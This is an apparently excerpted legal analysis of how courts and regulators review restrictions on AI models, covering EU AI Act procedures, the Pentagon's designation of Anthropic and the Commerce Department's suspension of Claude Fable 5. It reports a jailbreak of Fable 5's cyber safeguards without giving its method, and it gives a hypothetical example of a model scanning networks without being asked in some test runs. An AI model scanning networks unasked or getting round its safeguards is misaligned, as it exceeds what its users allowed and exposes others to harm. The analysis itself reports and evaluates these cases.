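The EU's AI Act has one procedure for national authorities that restrict AI systems and another for the European Commission when it restricts general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

National authorities use Articles 79 to 81. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The authority can impose a provisional ban or restriction only if the company fails to take adequate corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk.

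A national authority that imposes a restriction must notify the Commission and the other member states. Under the text adopted in 2024, the notice must describe the alleged breach, the risk and the company's arguments. A reviewer should compare the notice with the order the company received, because a reason that appears only in the notice may have been added after the restriction was imposed. If another member state objects within three months, or the Commission thinks the restriction breaches EU law, the Commission has six months from the notice to decide whether the restriction is justified. These periods shrink to 30 and 60 days if the authority says the system is one the Act prohibits outright. The restriction can stay in place throughout this process.

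The procedure has a narrow reach for now. It is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). But the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Until then, an authority will find it hard to show that a system has broken the postponed rules.

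A more likely target is an app that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Act has prohibited since 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) points out that an app doesn't break the law merely because someone could make it produce such images. If that isn't the app's purpose, the ban applies only when the images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes and the app lacks adequate safeguards. An order that mentions only a few shocking images would therefore leave out the part of the legal test about safeguards. If a later memo says the safeguards were weak, a reviewer should ask whether anyone had tested them before the ban.

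Articles 92 to 94 of the Act, as archived by AGORA, a collection of AI laws, set out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test a model itself to investigate risks on a European scale, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish it. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, but has to give its reasons. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are binding in practice, because the Commission can fine a developer who ignores one up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

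Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawing a model doesn't repeat this condition. A developer could argue that any request has to be "necessary and appropriate", and that a withdrawal can hardly be necessary if nobody has substantiated the risk. No court has yet ruled on this. The Commission can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer first and make the developer's commitments binding, so notes of those meetings could be the best record of the Commission's concerns at the time.

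Companies have the same basic procedural rights under both procedures, because the Act borrows them from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. Article 94 extends these rights to developers of general-purpose models. The authority has to state the exact grounds for its measure, send them without delay and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act immediately, but it has to hear the company as soon as possible and then promptly review the measure. This exception allows a late hearing but doesn't mention giving the grounds late.

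### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It does not appear to have used these powers to restrict any model, so there is no such restriction for a court to review. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was based on data protection law.

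The Commission's first formal step was to send developers requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and others covered copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and stressed that a request doesn't imply wrongdoing. It also noted that models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply, so a reviewer should check a model's release date before deciding whether the developer has broken a rule.

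Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies' systems before disclosing them publicly, and that officials said they might follow up more formally. If the Commission restricts one of those models next year and cites the attacks, it will be able to show that it knew about them before imposing the restriction, but not that they were the reason for it.

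### How the three systems differ

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do courts admit late reasons? | Only a fuller account of a reason the agency gave when it acted | Usually the same, but judges can exceptionally admit a correction or addition | Not if the authority gave no reasons; exceptionally, an explanation of inadequate ones |
| Do they review proportionality? | Not in general, though some constitutional claims bring similar tests | Yes, if the measure limits a human right; otherwise they mainly ask whether it was rational | Yes |
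| What happens to the measure meanwhile? | It stays unless a judge suspends it; an unlawful one may stay while the agency tries again | It stays unless a judge suspends it; judges usually cancel an unlawful one but can delay this | It stays unless a judge suspends it; annulment erases it from the start, but judges can preserve its effects for a while |

The outcome of the hospital case could depend on the difference over proportionality. An American judge would ask whether the agency had a sensible reason, considered at the time, for not letting hospitals keep using the model to transcribe notes. A European judge would also ask whether a complete ban was necessary, although judges usually give authorities some latitude on technical questions. An authority that overlooked transcription in May may still be able to prove in court that a partial ban wouldn't have protected patients.

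EU judges have also allowed a badly explained measure to stay in force while the authority tried again, much as American judges can under *Allied-Signal*. The Court of Justice first ruled for Kadi in September 2008 because nobody had told him the case against him or given him a hearing, but it left his assets frozen for up to three months so that the EU could correct this. The Commission sent him the UN's summary, considered his comments and listed him again on 28 November, just inside the deadline. In *Kadi II*, which concerned that second listing, the courts took until 2013 to settle that the Commission had never had the evidence to justify it.

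## One restriction before two courts: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The two courts that disagreed about Anthropic applied different procurement laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had made under section 3252. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation under section 4713. Both designations are dated 3 March, four days after Hegseth publicly announced the decision. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the two laws, but some came from how much weight the judges gave to the announcement coming before the designations.

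### From the ultimatum to the declarations

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance. Its usage policy for defense work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent the winter trading contract drafts with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this sequence for what followed:

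| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refuses, he will designate it a supply chain risk, or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump posts that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology |
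| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth posts that he is directing the department to designate Anthropic. He bars military contractors from any commercial activity with it and calls the decision final |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here" |
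| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 17 March | Michael swears that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation |
| 24 March | Michael swears a second declaration, which covers only the risk that Anthropic might alter future versions |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the restrictions until she can decide the case |

It isn't obvious on which of these dates the decision was made. The government chose 3 March, when Hegseth completed the formal process. Anthropic chose 27 February, because Hegseth had by then told the department to designate the company, rather than to consider whether it should. Lin thought the question was close and didn't settle it, since the designation failed on either date. There is also a case for 24 February, when Hegseth told Anthropic what he would do if it refused.

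### How Lin used the sequence

Lin inferred that officials had put the file together to justify a conclusion Hegseth had already announced. Michael wrote his memorandum on the first business day after the announcement, and the designation followed a day later. Apart from one vendor's report, everything the government offered to support the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or came from the lawsuit. The rest of the file covered several years of work with federal agencies and contained no supply chain concerns about Anthropic.

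The government replied that an official can want a result in advance, and cited *Biden v. Texas*. Lin pointed out that the homeland security department in that case had spent six weeks on a new decision about a question it had already considered. Six weeks isn't a legal minimum, and a department facing an emergency might have to decide over a weekend. But Hegseth's order kept Claude running at the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to explain if he feared that Anthropic was about to sabotage it.

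The file also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to find in writing that such measures aren't reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth made the finding in a stock sentence and sent the committees six identical letters that named no alternatives. Michael later swore that the department had considered some, but didn't name them. Lin concluded that Hegseth had never made the reasoned finding the law required. One alternative was to drop Claude under the ordinary procurement rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

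The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. He explained in a declaration that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but he didn't claim that anyone had amended the rule.

Michael's two declarations did the government more harm than good. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation, which had also been the main danger in his memorandum. A week later he no longer mentioned it, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The deployed model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it replaces the old one.

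Officials who learn they have misunderstood a technology should drop the mistaken claim, so this retreat doesn't by itself prove bad faith. But it does show what Hegseth would have learned if he had heard from Anthropic first. He would then have had to decide whether the remaining danger, a hidden fault in some future version, was serious enough to justify the designation.

Lin also compared what officials feared with how they behaved. Three days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. Two days after describing the company as hostile, Michael thought a deal was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cyber capabilities. The government argued that it would have stopped negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin saw the private negotiation, which was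 going well, as separate from the public punishment.

This evidence is much stronger against the claim that the Pentagon feared sabotage than against the claim that it disliked Anthropic's terms. Signing a contract with a saboteur, or forcing it to supply more software, would not make it safe. But either step would have solved the problem if the Pentagon's real objection was to the two restrictions. The government could not easily give that objection as its reason in Lin's court, because section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

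### What Lin did with late and outside evidence

Lin could have excluded Michael's two declarations because he wrote them after the designation. But the government had added them to the official file as a fuller explanation of its original reasoning, and she read them that way. She took the need for them as a sign that the earlier documents explained too little. The declarations clarified phrases in the memorandum, but they couldn't supply the missing discussion of alternatives, and comparing the two showed that the stated danger had changed.

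Lin treated Anthropic's late evidence in a similar way. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, explained in a declaration how the Pentagon tests and deploys models, which the official file didn't cover. She used the declaration as technical background and noted that the government also relied on it in its argument about testing.

The email of 4 March was outside the file, so Lin needed evidence of bad faith before she could consider it. She first found signs of pretext in the file, then admitted the email as further support, and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. This protects her finding, because an appeal court could exclude the email and still consider the rest of her reasoning. The court's review of Anthropic's constitutional claims was not limited to the file.

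Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who works for the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allowed. It doesn't explain why Hegseth also barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute let him do that.

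### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic took the section 4713 designation straight to the D.C. Circuit, so no trial judge had examined the evidence first. It also had to sue before seeing the full decision. Anthropic told the appeals court that it received the determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March, ten days after filing.

In April, the panel refused to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

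At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust and the prospect that Anthropic would draw new red lines.

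Katsas suggested setting aside one of the agency's reasons and deciding whether the others are enough. European judges took that approach in *Kadi II*, but *Chenery* makes it harder for an American court to do the same unless the agency would clearly have acted on the remaining reasons alone.

The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Claude had declined some tasks from government users, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use it in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage".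 The government had abandoned its claim about deployed models here too, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory push updates.

The wording of section 4713 made this reasoning possible. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do, while section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's conclusion that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That sentence is about Anthropic's motive and doesn't make Hegseth's irrelevant. The majority considered his separately when it dealt with free speech.

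The majority rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. It also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest them. It treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

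Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk quotes her. In her view, Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position, saying she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk.) Her objection doesn't depend on when Hegseth wrote down his reasons, so it would apply equally if he had recorded them all the previous autumn.

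### The second decision in June

Unlike Lin's case, the Washington case also covered the Pentagon's decision on 3 June to reaffirm the designation, which Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. Anthropic challenged that decision as well. The court combined the two cases, asked for more written argument and rejected both challenges in September.

Three months is long enough for a serious second look, so the June decision could in principle have fixed the problem of late reasons. Under *Regents*, that depends on whether the Pentagon made a new decision or only defended the one it made in March. A new decision could draw on what the Pentagon had since learned about how Claude works. To tell whether it decided again, a reviewer should look for any sign that the outcome was open, such as a discussion of Anthropic's evidence about deployed models or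 of a narrower exclusion.

### Which reasons came first

Some of the Pentagon's reasons were older than others. The California file allows a reviewer to label the main ones for both of the dates that the parties proposed:

| Reason | Earliest trace | If Hegseth decided on 27 February | If he decided on 3 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's terms give it a veto over the military | Hegseth's remarks on 24 February | Contemporaneous | Contemporaneous |
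| Anthropic put public pressure on the department | The posts of 27 February | Contemporaneous | Contemporaneous |
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Michael's memorandum of 2 March | New | Contemporaneous, later abandoned |
| Anthropic could tamper with future versions | Michael's memorandum of 2 March | New | Contemporaneous |
| Claude refused tasks at a federal health agency | An email during the negotiations, then Michael's March declarations | Known, but reliance unproven | Known, but reliance unproven |

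Section 3252 required a risk of sabotage, and the two sabotage reasons first appeared after the announcement. Section 4713, as the majority read it, required only that Anthropic could control how Claude behaved, and the complaint about that control was the government's oldest reason. The government therefore needed a different reason under each statute, and only the one it needed in Washington was on record before 27 February.

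The former national security officials complained that the rationales came after the decision. This is accurate for the sabotage rationale but much less so for the one about contract terms. Even so, Hegseth's early remarks were about who should make military decisions, while the majority was concerned that the software might not work when needed. At best, the majority's concern elaborates on Hegseth's. If no document from before 3 March expressed the majority's concern, a strict judge could have called it new.

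The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its usage policy for defense work technologically. Lin found that it couldn't and that the policy was purely contractual, whereas the majority believed that Anthropic could enforce its terms through training. The incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention doesn't resolve this, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more safeguards than the version Anthropic built for national security work. A reviewer would learn more from giving that version the disputed tasks and counting how often it refuses than from reading either court's file.

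### Where timing made the difference

Both courts applied the First Amendment, so differences between the statutes can't fully explain why they disagreed about retaliation. Neither court doubted that Anthropic's refusal had mattered, but they differed over whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

Lin noted that the government acted the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had threatened the same measures two days before the statement and had tied them to the contract. On 9 January he had also told the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so he had reasons for wanting the term that went beyond Anthropic. Amodei's statement came too late to have caused the threat, but his January essay and his 12 February *New York Times* interview could have.

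The documents are stronger evidence for Lin than the timing is. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When a decision-maker gives someone's speech as a reason in the decision itself, a reviewer hardly needs to infer that motive from the timing.

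The scope of each measure also matters. A refused contract term is a convincing reason to end a contract, and perhaps to keep Claude out of systems where a refusal could be dangerous, but it is a poor reason to stop a caterer with a Pentagon contract from using Claude to write menus. Lin reviewed the posts and the designation together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion. A reviewer could therefore accept the contract explanation for the exclusion and Lin's explanation for the rest, though Michael's complaint about the press would still count against the exclusion.

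The two courts' treatment of procedural errors is harder to reconcile. The government told Lin there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". She saw a decision fixed in advance as a sign of pretext, and said better information might still have changed Hegseth's mind. In Washington, the majority thought nothing would have changed his mind, which helped the government because it made the missing steps harmless.

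Under the majority's approach, the less willing an official is to listen, the easier it is to excuse his failure to hold a hearing. That approach is more defensible if the facts Anthropic would have presented were irrelevant under section 4713, and some were. Showing that nobody could switch off a deployed model would not have answered a worry about refusals trained into it. But Anthropic could also have explained the incident at the health agency, and Amodei could have repeated that the company had no objection to the overseas operation. Both points concerned the evidence the majority relied on.

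Five weeks earlier, in the case of the sensor maker Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. If the full court takes up Anthropic's case, it will have to decide whether the two rulings are compatible.

### Should deference follow expertise?

Just Security's proposal to defer on operational judgments but test punishments for pretext works well in the clearest cases. Replacing Claude on a military network is an operational judgment, while forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic is closer to a punishment.

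The designations are harder to classify because each keeps a supplier out of sensitive work and also labels it a danger to national security. A judge can't decide whether to test for pretext by first asking whether the designation was a punishment, because that is what the test is meant to determine. Comparing the scope of the restriction with that of the danger avoids this circular reasoning, but in the California case it would favour the government, because the formal designation covered only national security systems, where sabotage would matter most.

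The proposal would be better if it had reviewers ask whether anyone used the relevant expertise before the decision. In the California case, the official whose assessment the rules required didn't write one. Michael did, but he was negotiating against the company and got the main technical point wrong, so a judge would have only his job title as a reason to defer to his memorandum.

The most difficult part is Swingle's argument that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. It fits *Egan*, the security clearance case, quite well, and no software test can refute it. But in that case the Navy had a criminal record to go on. If officials distrust a supplier because it criticised them, they aren't using knowledge that judges lack. Judges could reasonably defer to the Pentagon on how much doubt about a supplier it can tolerate, while deciding for themselves whether the reason for that doubt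 is lawful.

Under that approach, Lin's result stands. The result in Washington becomes less certain but could survive, because the military is the one to judge whether a supplier's terms are unworkable in combat. Its survival would depend on whether officials really made that judgment in March.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also said that the court had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

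The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still side with the Pentagon.

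In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction in April but didn't ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against a temporary injunction usually becomes pointless once the judge makes a final decision, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the August ruling.

In the meantime, contractors can't rely on Anthropic's win in California. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed to win only one of the cases, and that businesses using Claude for federal work face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic gets the Washington ruling overturned.

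## Emergency restrictions whose reasons follow later

As the earlier probability calculation showed, a missing memo is less suspicious in an emergency, because someone who thinks an AI model is helping attackers right now will switch it off before writing anything down.

Urgency excuses a late explanation only if there was a real emergency, and an official who doesn't want to explain a decision has an obvious motive to declare one. The California court found no urgency in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A reviewer should therefore find out when the official learned of the danger, how long they waited to act, and what they left running in the meantime.

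A real emergency explains only why the record is short. It doesn't excuse a false reason, a restriction much wider than the danger, or weeks of silence. It also doesn't excuse deleting messages, which may be the only record of a rushed decision.

### What someone can write in an hour

Four things fit on half a page: the harm the decision-maker fears, the evidence in hand, the scope of the restriction and the date it expires. In the running example, the developer that cut off outside coding tools on 2 March could have written this:

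> Our model scanned the network without being asked in 3 of 40 test runs. We fear it will do the same on customers' networks. We are switching the feature off in outside tools but not in our own. The restriction ends on 16 March unless we renew it.

Writing the third sentence would have been useful in itself, because the author would have noticed that it needed a reason. The expiry date matters because without one the decision-maker may never have to revisit the subject.

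The US Federal Aviation Administration did most of this when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, the second three days before the grounding. On 12 March the agency had said it had no basis for a grounding. In its emergency order the next day, it cited new information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which suggested similarities between the two flights. The agency didn't claim to know the cause and wanted to investigate whether the crashes shared one. The order named the two versions of the aircraft it covered and let airlines seek permission for flights without passengers, for example to reach a repair base.

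The agency gave a reason specific enough to check, even if a skeptic could say that it gave in to pressure because most other countries had already grounded the aircraft. Canada's transport minister had cited satellite data that same morning, so a reviewer could have compared the agency's reason with an outside record. The order's weak point was that it had no expiry date, and the agency didn't lift it until November 2020.

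### The Fable 5 directive

Claude Fable 5 had been available for three days when the Commerce Department restricted it. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

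Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials suggested he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

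Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without saying what it was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

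Bloomberg and Reuters both obtained copies of the letter but described it differently. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the same newspaper, says he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

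Both descriptions can be right. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that one of the rules Lutnick cited lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of that kind of diversion. He could invoke the risk without saying why he thought it existed, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details. On these accounts, the letter stated the feared harm and the restriction's scope but gave no evidence, and it applied "until further notice".

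Officials and people close to them offered more reasons over the next three days, mostly without giving their names:

- On 13 June David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports this along with an unnamed source's claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.
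- On 14 June a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports.
- On 15 June officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

The complaint about the executive order is the weakest of these reasons, because the order only set up voluntary cooperation and the complaint surfaced three days after the letter. Sacks's account is stronger, because both sides had discussed the jailbreak on 12 June.

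The suspicion about China first became public on 13 June, but it may predate the jailbreak. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If these accounts are right, officials had time to write down their reasons, and a reviewer may find this one in the contemporaneous record. But some officials may have seen Amazon's report as an opportunity to get the controls they already wanted.

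The two sides' accounts compare as follows:

| Issue | Government officials and their allies | Anthropic | Common ground or independent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was the release approved? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead | The government explicitly approved it | Neither side has published an approval |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was minor, and weaker models could do the same | Both agree that Amazon found a way around a safeguard |
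| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the problem | The company didn't refuse to resolve it | The models were still online when the letter came |
| Did Chinese access matter? | It was part of the reason | Officials didn't raise it in the talks about the jailbreak | Anthropic had already cut off a telecoms company at the government's request |

Anthropic has published some evidence on the second row. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. It adds that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Nearly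 80 security experts asked for the controls to be lifted, while Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Most of this comes from Anthropic or people it chose to consult. Anthropic has also added to its account. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code. An independent evaluator could settle much of the argument by repeating Amazon's test on several models and checking whether the flaws were already public. That still wouldn't show that officials were unreasonable on 12 June, when they might have feared that a narrow jailbreak was the first sign of a broader one.

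### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to it, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

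By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for risky requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. It calls these commitments, but a reviewer would need the correspondence to learn which of them the government had demanded.

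The terms on which a restricted model returns are evidence of what worried the decision-maker. Fable 5 came back with a fix for the jailbreak, while Mythos 5 came back first to organizations the government had approved. This suggests that officials had a different concern about each model, which would help explain why they restricted Mythos 5 at all. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict a model that already had fewer of them. The promises about future models go well beyond both concerns, so a reviewer should also consider whether officials wanted leverage over later releases.

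Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the center had reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. The center's dated test results would show whether it had reached that view by then.

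### Why judges can do less about export orders

Congress exempted most work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on procedure and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821, with an exception connected with penalties). A challenger therefore can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to have an export directive set aside as arbitrary, or to hold Lutnick to the reasons on file on 12 June. If the Commerce Department had used a different law, a judge could have reviewed whether its reasons were adequate under that Act.

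Challengers can still bring constitutional claims. They can also argue that the department acted outside its powers, but this rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company argued that Commerce had no power to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit said such a claim requires showing that the department violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it declined to suspend the listing.

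Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June. It argued, with some good evidence, that the order exceeded the department's powers. Mondaq cites three advisory opinions from between 2009 and 2014 in which the department didn't treat remote access to cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they didn't already cover it. But a ruling on those points wouldn't show why Lutnick acted, and Fable 5 came back eight days after Legion sued anyway.

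Other reviewers can look for the documents that the use of these powers should have produced. Lutnick relied partly on a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and the statute provides for an interagency process to identify them. If that process covered models like Fable 5 before 12 June, there should be records of it. There should also be an assessment of the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department's inspector general or a congressional committee could ask for both, because the exemption restricts only what courts can review.

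### When the government can skip the warning

The secretary of state designated an Iranian opposition group with an office in Washington as an alias of a foreign terrorist organization. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that the designation complied with the statute but violated due process, because the group had no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

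The government normally has to tell the organization what it is planning, disclose the unclassified material it is relying on and let the organization respond at least in writing. It can skip these steps only by showing a need for urgency in the particular case. A general reference to national security isn't enough. The court nevertheless left the designation in force while the secretary heard the organization's side.

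In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. The Pentagon's label had damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that Hesai had a right to notice because the label did both, and that damage to its reputation alone would not have been enough.

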